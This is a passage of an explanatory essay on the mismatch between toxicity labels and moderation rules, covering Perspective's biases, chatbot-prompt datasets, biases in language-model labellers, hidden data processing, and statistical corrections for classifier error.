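| To test what language models write, or the prompts people give them | 61 |

Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also likely to make people leave a discussion. The instructions to annotators treated either condition as enough, so the labels were broader than the published definition. Some researchers later moved further from that definition by using toxicity scores to measure political incivility. For tweets by members of the US Congress, the scores matched human labels poorly, with an F1 score of at most 0.33 at any cutoff.

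The material that Perspective scored changed as well. Perspective gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. It also flagged African-American English, and comments in which gay or transgender people described themselves, too often. When a developer uses such scores to filter a language model's training text, less of these people's writing remains in it. If the developer then tests the model with Perspective, the test can't detect what the filter removed, because both use the same classifier.

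Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, including evidence of its bias. Perspective did better than academic models at finding hate speech in realistic conditions, though it still did badly. The evidence supports a narrower criticism, that people used the same score for many purposes without checking whether it worked for each.

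Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service for Perspective and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Perspective's users will have to choose a replacement, and language models are the obvious candidates.

### From public comments to chatbot prompts

A classifier can fail on a new kind of material even if its training data was labelled correctly. People posting under a news article mostly express opinions, whereas people using a chatbot ask questions and give instructions. A classifier trained on the comments may miss a polite request for something vile, because the request contains few of the words that mark an abusive comment.

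Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, measured the effect of this change. They collected 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, in March and April 2023, and labelled about 7% of them toxic. At the recommended cutoff of 0.7, Perspective found only 2.7% of the toxic prompts, although 90.9% of the prompts it flagged were toxic.

They also trained copies of one small language model on different datasets and tested them all on the chatbot prompts. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that were toxic, recall is the share of toxic prompts that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two.

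| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jigsaw's online comments | 57.1% | 19.0% | 28.4 |
| Abusive conversations with earlier AI systems | 59.5% | 46.7% | 51.6 |
| Six older datasets combined | 50.2% | 37.2% | 42.7 |
| Chatbot prompts from the same source as the test | 75.9% | 68.7% | 72.1 |

Of the six older datasets, the one made up of conversations with earlier AI systems most resembled the new material and gave the best results, although they varied a lot between training runs. Adding the other five datasets to it did not help. Lin and colleagues report that their own data gave the best results, even compared with datasets ten times as large. This fits the earlier argument that more examples with factual labels only bring the model closer to the wrong answers.

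However, what counted as toxic changed as well as the material. Lin and colleagues based their labels on a published definition of undesired content instead of Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. They also counted jailbreaks as toxic. These are prompts written to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, which an annotator of news comments would never have seen. Jailbreaks made up about a quarter of the toxic prompts, and Perspective caught 1.2% of them. The experiment can't show how much of Perspective's failure came from unfamiliar wording and how much from the change in what counted as toxic.

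The researchers also used Perspective to save work. They treated 4,668 prompts with very low scores as non-toxic without reading them, after estimating from a trial that this would miss about 1 toxic prompt in 48. They left those prompts out of the test, which probably made Perspective's measured performance slightly better, since it would have missed any toxic prompts among them.

### Language models and the word "you"

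Yue tested language models as replacements for crowd labellers. The study used 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments and gave Claude Haiku 5.5 the same question and definitions that the crowd had received. In the main test, Haiku was also given each comment on its own, as the crowd had been, so the question, information and material all matched and only the labeller differed.

Haiku tended to mistake addressing somebody for being rude to them. It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered acceptable, it flagged 12% of those with no "you" or related word, such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10% respectively.

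This bias changes what researchers would conclude about whether online arguments become more toxic as they go on. People deep in a thread are usually answering someone, so they write "you" more often. Among acceptable comments, 23% of those that opened a thread contained such a word, compared with 61% of those at least six replies down. Toxicity rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but fell by 0.12 points according to the crowd's.

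Ordinary mistakes could not have produced this reversal. If a labeller's errors have nothing to do with a comment's position in the thread, then

measured slope = true slope × (share of toxic comments flagged − share of acceptable comments flagged)

On a sample of about 60,000 comments, Haiku flagged 65% of the toxic comments and 18.8% of the acceptable ones. If these rates were the same at every depth, the errors would have weakened the trend from −0.12 to about −0.06, but they couldn't have turned it into a rise. To do that, the errors must become more common with depth. Yue gives an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every depth. A labeller finds 80% of them, but it also flags 5% of the acceptable comments that open a thread, and one percentage point more at each level below. Its labels would show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level, even though the true rate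 is constant.

To check whether the pronoun itself was responsible, Yue changed "you" to the third person throughout the sample and had Haiku label it again. This removed 67% of the false rise. Giving Haiku the previous comment as well increased the false rise among replies from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level. Telling it that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself also made the false rise larger.

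High overall agreement with people doesn't rule out this kind of error. Yue proves that a labeller with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 against the crowd, which most researchers would consider excellent, could still produce a trend anywhere from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. So a team that has checked a labeller on one mix of comments can't assume its error rate will hold on another. Detoxify, an older classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, came much closer to the crowd's trend (a rise of 0.01 points per level) when Yue set it to flag as many comments as the crowd did.

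Yue also tested Haiku on comments from Reddit, the social network Gab and Wikipedia's discussion pages. Haiku flagged acceptable comments containing "you" 2.9 to 7.8 percentage points more often than those without it, even when asked the same question as each dataset's annotators. In conversations between people and chatbots, the word made no overall difference, although Haiku flagged turns that used it three or more times more often. Most acceptable turns in a chatbot conversation address the other party anyway. A developer who found the bias in news comments and corrected it might therefore be correcting a fault that hardly exists in a chatbot.

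### Hidden processing of the data

Software can alter the data without anyone recording it, even when the question, the information and the kind of material all match. The clearest evidence comes from medical scanning. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit data crimes*, call the reuse of public data for a different task "off-label", the term doctors use for prescribing a drug for an unapproved purpose.

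An MRI scanner measures a grid of frequencies, with broad shapes near the centre and fine detail towards the edges, and a computer turns the grid into an image. Because scans are slow, researchers develop algorithms that produce a good image from only part of the grid. This work requires raw measurements, but few public databases have them. Many researchers instead download finished images, run the calculation backwards to create artificial measurements, and hide some of these from the algorithm to test it.

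Finished images have usually been processed by other software. Scanners commonly surround the measured grid with zeros, which makes the image larger and smoother. When a researcher reverses the calculation to recover the grid, every point looks like a real measurement, but the real ones are all in the middle. Tests usually keep more points near the centre than near the edges. In one example, a test kept 38% of the real measurements, but the researcher would report 17%, because that was the share of the whole grid.

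JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding detail, makes the test easier in another way. It leaves a simpler image, which is easier to reconstruct, and the researcher scores the reconstruction against that same compressed image, so the score doesn't reflect the lost detail. In the experiments, the measured error fell as compression increased, even though the images looked worse.

Shimron and colleagues started with real raw measurements and added each kind of processing themselves, so they could be confident that the processing caused the difference. They tested three well-known types of algorithm and reported artificial improvements of up to 48%, although under the heaviest compression the error in one setting fell by 67%. They also trained a neural network on images with the extra zeros and then gave it data without them. Its performance dropped by as much as 47%, and some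 fine details in the knee became hard to see.

Some researchers defend testing on processed data by arguing that they only want to know which algorithm is best, and that such data are equally easy for every algorithm. Shimron and colleagues accept that this is sometimes useful. But readers also compare absolute figures across papers, such as how much faster a scan could be. A team that tests on raw data may then struggle to publish because its results look worse.

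No annotator misread a question in these experiments, so better labelling wouldn't have helped. The researchers recommend that dataset publishers describe every processing step, and that users look for signs of processing and estimate its effect. The lunch inspector's engineers could run a few hundred of the canteen's images through the diary app's software and see whether the classifier labels them differently.

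Online services can add hidden steps. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation, so an insult at the end of a long comment had no effect on the score. Jigsaw also retrained the model from time to time without letting users choose a version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for testing language models, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used toxicity test.

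Retraining Perspective was reasonable because slurs and coded insults change, but it meant that a researcher who compared an old model's published score with a new model's recent score was partly comparing two versions of Perspective. Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that later tools can be compared against a fixed reference. Nobody will be able to score any other text with Perspective after 31 December 2026.

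## Whether a mismatched dataset can be corrected

A team that has inherited factual labels, or a classifier trained on them, may not have to start again. It can measure the mismatch, change the classifier's cutoff, correct the totals it reports, or retrain the classifier on a small number of normative labels. It can also replace the classifier with a language model given the rule. Every option needs some normative labels from the deployment context, if only to check the result, but how many varies a lot.

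### A small test set

The easiest step is to have people apply the rule to a random sample of the items the classifier will judge, and to compare their verdicts with its output. This measures the mismatch but does not reduce it.

It takes few verdicts to find a large average gap. Suppose a classifier fails 50% of a school district's lunches, and the district knows this figure almost exactly because it has run the classifier on thousands of them. It then asks one person about each of m randomly chosen lunches. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, it needs m to be about

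7.84 × n(1 − n) / g²

where g is the gap and n is the share of lunches that people fail. (The constant is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, which come from the 5% level and the 80% chance.) The last column of the table is for a team that has no earlier figure and must put the factual question and the rule question to two new groups.

| True gap | Verdicts needed if the classifier's rate is known | Answers needed in each of two new groups |
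| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 points | About 40 | About 90 |
| 10 points | About 190 | About 380 |
| 5 points | About 780 | About 1,560 |

At a minute per lunch, 190 verdicts take a little over three hours. The district should spread them over several inspectors, because otherwise it might mistake one person's habits for a gap. It needs fewer verdicts if it compares the classifier and the inspectors lunch by lunch. If 12% of all lunches fail with the classifier but pass with the inspectors, and 2% pass with the classifier but fail with the inspectors, the gap is still 10 points but about 100 verdicts are enough.

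The classifier could fail too many pizzas and too few puddings and still have an average gap of zero, because the errors would cancel out. The district should therefore also count how often the classifier and the inspectors disagree. Finding a 10-point gap on one particular lunch is much harder, since it takes about 190 people's answers about that lunch.

### Moving the cutoff

If the classifier is too strict, the obvious fix is to raise its cutoff. This requires only labels to choose the new cutoff and a separate batch to test it. It works if people rank items in the same order under both questions.

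Suppose the school wants an inspector to look at any lunch if at least 40% of people who know the rule would say it breaks the rule. The school needs to know this share, n, but its classifier has learned d, the share of people whose factual answers imply a violation.

| Lunch | d | n | Should an inspector look? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaded chicken | 0.80 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Fishcake | 0.65 | 0.45 | Yes |
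| Potato wedges | 0.55 | 0.35 | No |

With a cutoff of 0.4, the classifier sends all three lunches to the inspector. If the cutoff is raised to 0.6, it sends only the chicken and the fishcake, which is what the school wants. The gap is 20 points for every lunch here, but raising the cutoff would still work if the gaps differed, as long as the order of the lunches stayed the same.

Suppose item A has d = 0.6 and n = 0.3, while item B has d = 0.5 and n = 0.45. The school wants the inspector to see B but not A. A cutoff below 0.5 sends both, a cutoff above 0.6 sends neither, and a cutoff between them sends only A. No cutoff sends only B, because the classifier scores A higher than B.

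Which case is more common depends partly on why the gap exists. If the gap comes from caution about accusing people, both groups should rank items in much the same order, and a higher cutoff should remove most of the gap. If it comes from attention to the rule's purpose, the order could differ, because a large, gentle dog could have a high d and a low n, while a smaller dog that snarls could have a low d and a high n.

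Balagopalan and colleagues found that their two kinds of label still differed when they varied the share of annotators needed to count an item as a violation. That doesn't rule out this repair, because the two columns in the table above would also lead to different decisions at many shared cutoffs, yet they agree when given separate cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.4.

Kumar and colleagues found some evidence that new cutoffs can adapt one set of scores to different judgements. They kept Perspective's toxicity scores and chose a separate cutoff for each survey participant, based on which comments that person wanted to see online. Average accuracy rose from 0.37 with a single cutoff to 0.68, which they report as an 86% improvement, and accuracy improved for 71.5% of participants. Choosing cutoffs by demographic group, such as age group, improved accuracy by at most 20.6%.

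I think the 86% figure overstates what personal cutoffs can do. Kumar and colleagues chose the single cutoff to maximise the F1 score, and about two in three of its flags were wrong, so flagging nothing would have been more accurate. Each participant rated only 20 comments, and they don't mention testing the personal cutoffs on new ones. For 21.6% of participants, the best cutoff was zero, which flags everything.

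A cutoff can also correct the total number of flags but leave them on the wrong comments. Yue had Claude Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many as the crowd had, but about a third of the false rise in toxicity with reply depth remained.

### Correcting a rate with known errors

Sometimes nobody needs a verdict on each item. A district may only want to know what share of its lunches break the rule, and it can estimate that from a faulty classifier if it knows how often the classifier is wrong. The classifier's flags include the true violations it catches and the acceptable lunches it wrongly fails, so

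observed rate = true rate × true-positive rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

and rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose the classifier fails 40% of lunches. On the test set, it failed 90% of the lunches that inspectors failed and 20% of those they passed. The corrected estimate of the share that inspectors would fail is (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 29%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and researchers now apply it to language models that grade other models' answers.

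The correction assumes that the error rates from the test set also hold for the items the team is measuring. They can hold even when violations become more common. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the correction stayed within about 0.7 percentage points of the truth on average when only the share of positive items changed. An alternative method, which recalibrated a continuous score, was off by as much as 14 points.

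The correction gives misleading results when errors are more common for some kinds of item than others. Suppose a district has two schools of equal size. North serves a lot of oven-baked breaded food, which the classifier often mistakes for fried food, and South serves hardly any. The classifier catches 90% of violations at both schools.

| | North | South |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lunches that inspectors would fail | 20% | 20% |
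| Acceptable lunches that the classifier fails | 35% | 5% |
| All lunches that the classifier fails | 46% | 22% |
| Rate after correction with the district's average errors | 37% | 3% |

The corrected rates average 20%, so the district's overall figure is right. But the schools are equally good, and the correction has widened the false difference between them from 24 points to 34. It subtracts the same false-positive rate from both schools' rates, which leaves the difference unchanged, and then divides by 0.7, which enlarges it. The correction also enlarged the false rise in Yue's result for Haiku, from 0.93 points per level of reply to 2.02.

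This problem gets worse as the denominator shrinks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied the effect of measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reusing them for another's. On biology questions from an exam benchmark, the denominator was about 0.3 higher for one model's answers than for the other's, with either of two judges. One comparison that used the same error rates for both models confidently ranked them in the wrong order. In simulations with a poor judge and a mismatch of that size, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one.

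Researchers sometimes have to make this assumption without being able to check it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, and corrected the totals with error rates from 164 pairs. The full set included pairs of comments from two different human reviewers, but the 164 did not. The paper calls the assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested".

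### Combining cheap labels with a random sample

A safer method uses a random sample of good labels to measure the average error directly. In prediction-powered inference, the team subtracts that average error from the cheap labels' overall rate:

corrected rate = rate among all cheap labels − average of (cheap label − good label) in the sample

If the classifier fails 40% of all lunches, and in the sample it fails 41% while inspectors fail 29%, the district subtracts the 12-point difference from 40% to get a corrected rate of 28%. The formula doesn't use true-positive or false-positive rates, so it works even if the errors cluster, because a random sample contains each kind of lunch, and the classifier's mistakes on it, in roughly the true proportion. To compare North with South, the district would sample from each school. On average it would find an excess of 26 points at North and 2 at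 South, and it would correct both rates to 20%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate is right on average for any sample size, and that in large samples it is more precise than the correction from error rates. Their formulas also show how much a mismatched dataset still helps. Suppose the district has inspectors' verdicts on a random 300 lunches and, for 10,000 others, the output of the classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly fails 20% of acceptable lunches.

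| Method | 95% margin of error | Number of verdicts that would be as precise on their own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors' verdicts only | ±5.1 points | 300 |
| Correction from error rates | ±6.2 points | About 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.6 points | About 370 |
| The same, with a tuned weight on the classifier | ±3.9 points | About 500 |

The tuned version relies less on the classifier when the classifier often disagrees with the inspectors. At best, 10,000 free but mismatched labels are worth about 200 extra verdicts. That is useful if each verdict takes an expert ten minutes, but hardly useful if a crowd worker can supply one for a few cents. The correction from error rates does worse here than ignoring the classifier.

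Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, lets a team check doubtful items more often than obvious ones. Suppose the district checks a doubtful tray with probability one quarter, and a model predicts 0.6 for it. If the district doesn't check the tray, it keeps the 0.6. If it does check, and the inspector passes the tray (a label of 0), the corrected value is

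0.6 + 4 × (0 − 0.6) = −1.8

Over many such trays, the average is ¼ × (−1.8) + ¾ × 0.6 = 0, which matches the inspector's verdict. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explains that this holds however wrong the cheap labels are, as long as the team knows each item's probability of being sampled.

These methods correct averages and trends, so a value of −1.8 can't show whether one caterer's tray broke the rule. The 2023 paper lists classifying individual cases among the tasks its method wasn't built for. It also lists handling changes in the population, so a sample from this year's menus can't correct next year's figures.

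Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, compared the two methods on four collections of text, using labels from four language models. The methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels, so the researchers started there. On average, both methods came closer to the results from a fully expert-labelled dataset than the expert sample alone did. Design-based supervised learning was usually the better of the two, but on a collection of misinformation it did worse than the expert labels alone, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

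Any fault in the good labels also carries over into the correction. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, study the common case where ordinary annotators label the sample and an expert reviews only some of it. They use the expert's decisions to correct the annotators' labels, then use those corrected labels to correct the automated ones. When the annotators' labels contained useful information, this reduced the typical error in their experiments by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone.

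These corrections treat the label that the expert procedure would assign as the truth. When data is repurposed, a correction can therefore only bring the figures closer to the answer to the question the experts were asked about the sample. If the district asks a chef whether each sampled lunch is fried, it will get an accurate estimate of how many lunches are fried, but it still won't know how many break the rule.

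### Fine-tuning on normative labels

A team can improve the verdicts on individual items by fine-tuning its classifier, which means training it further on a small set of normative labels. The classifier has already learned from the factual labels what frying looks like, so it only has to learn from the new ones how people apply the rule. Unlike a new cutoff, fine-tuning can change the order of items A and B, as long as the lunches people forgive look different from those they don't.

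A small calculation shows why using both kinds of label can be better than using either alone. In the earlier example of a lunch with d = 0.6 and n = 0.4, six rule answers and an unlimited number of factual labels each left an expected squared error of 0.04. If the school averages the two estimates equally, the error falls to

0.5² × 0.04 + 0.5² × 0.04 = 0.02

With 24 people's answers, the error from normative labels alone is 0.010, and the best mixture (80% normative) reduces it only to 0.008. The factual labels therefore help most when normative labels are very scarce. Nobody knows the gap beforehand, so the team would have to choose the amount of fine-tuning by testing on held-back normative labels.

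Balagopalan and colleagues suggest fine-tuning as "a potential remedy" but do not test it as one. Their experiment on comments comes close to a test. Their language model had already been trained on the toxicity labels in Civil Comments, so the version then trained on normative labels was in effect a fine-tuned toxicity model. It did better than the version trained on constructed judgements, although the evidence for a difference was weak.

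This suggests that a model with a background in toxicity labels can still learn from normative ones, but it doesn't show that the background helped, because both versions had it. The training set was also large, with about 24,000 labels on 1,200 comments. Between 5% and 50% of the normative data was enough to match all the constructed judgements, but that is roughly 1,200 to 12,000 labels, so "a few" may mean more than a thousand.

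Fine-tuning also helps language models apply written definitions. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, mention earlier research in which fine-tuning substantially improved a model's sorting of news reports about political violence. But they warn that if the definitions are unclear, fine-tuning may only teach a model to reproduce the existing labels without improving the measurement. Like any model trained on normative labels, a fine-tuned classifier also needs new labels when the rule changes.

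### Models that read the rule

A team can avoid retraining by using a model that reads the rule each time it judges an item. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for this purpose in 2025. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) describes it as a pair of models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, that classify content under a policy the user supplies. Their weights are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The developer puts the school's meal code in the model's instructions and edits the text when the code changes.

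This removes the original mismatch, because the model judges whether the rule was violated and doesn't need factual labels for that rule. This approach assumes that the written rule contains what people use to apply it, and that the model interprets the rule as they do.

Measured accuracy varies with the test. In one comparison in *CourtGuard* (2026), the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model was right 91.9% of the time. *AdaGuard* (2026) introduces newer and smaller models that also read a policy. The 4-billion-parameter model was 89.3% accurate on the project's own test, while an 8-billion-parameter model was 76.8% accurate on DynaBench, which uses a different collection of rules. A team with its own rule is in a situation more like the DynaBench test, so a developer's headline figure may not apply.

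Long policies with exceptions are harder. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each with three versions of a policy, and asked them to name every rule the conversation broke and no others. GPT-5.5 did best of the models tested.

| Policy | Cases in which GPT-5.5 named exactly the right rules |
| --- | --- |
| Rules that apply independently | 54.0% |
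| Rules with exceptions and extra conditions | 35.3% |
| The same structure, rewritten with invented concepts | 12.9% |

This measure is much stricter than yes-or-no accuracy. The policies average about 20 rules each, and a model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get the whole set right in only 54% of cases. The test dates from June 2026, so newer models may do better. But the drop between the first two rows matters for real codes, which are full of exceptions. A rule might ban fried food except on the last day of term, or allow it only with two portions of vegetables.

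None of these scores measures how often a model agrees with the people who enforce a particular rule. Language models wrote the conversations and policies in *SafePyramid* and helped decide the correct answers, which domain experts then reviewed. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can follow a written policy. But a school's inspectors may know things that the policy leaves out, such as how much frying they have treated as "significant" in the past.

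Tai and Li give an example of how much a codebook can omit. A political scientist wrote one for deciding whether politicians' statements about European summits claimed credit, shared it or shifted blame. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. Other people who applied the published codebook on their own reached only about 0.43. The original coders had presumably settled many doubtful cases in discussion without writing the answers down. A language model working from the codebook would lack those answers too.

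Better wording can recover some of this knowledge. In a codebook for reports of political violence in Pakistan, Tai and Li found that the definition of assassination required deliberate targeting, but the instruction beneath it was to use the label whenever somebody found a body with bullet wounds. They added the targeting condition to that instruction and clarified when to use the category "other". On 1,045 new reports, the F1 score for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. But not every change carries over between models. One revision to the summit codebook raised Gemma's F1 score for shared credit by 0.044 and lowered Llama's by 0.029.

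Tai and Li needed human labels throughout this work. They used 573 labelled reports to find the faults in the violence codebook and another 1,045 to test the changes. They also had to read individual cases, because some apparent mistakes came from the human labels. Coders had given different labels to almost identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses.

A team whose model reads the rule therefore needs normative labels for evaluation rather than training. A few hundred verdicts might replace many thousands, but without them the team can't know whether its model, like the judge in *PROBE*, finds violations far more often than people do. When the school rewrites its code, an engineer can update the model's instructions the same afternoon, but inspectors have to judge a new sample of lunches under the new code before anyone knows how well the model applies it.
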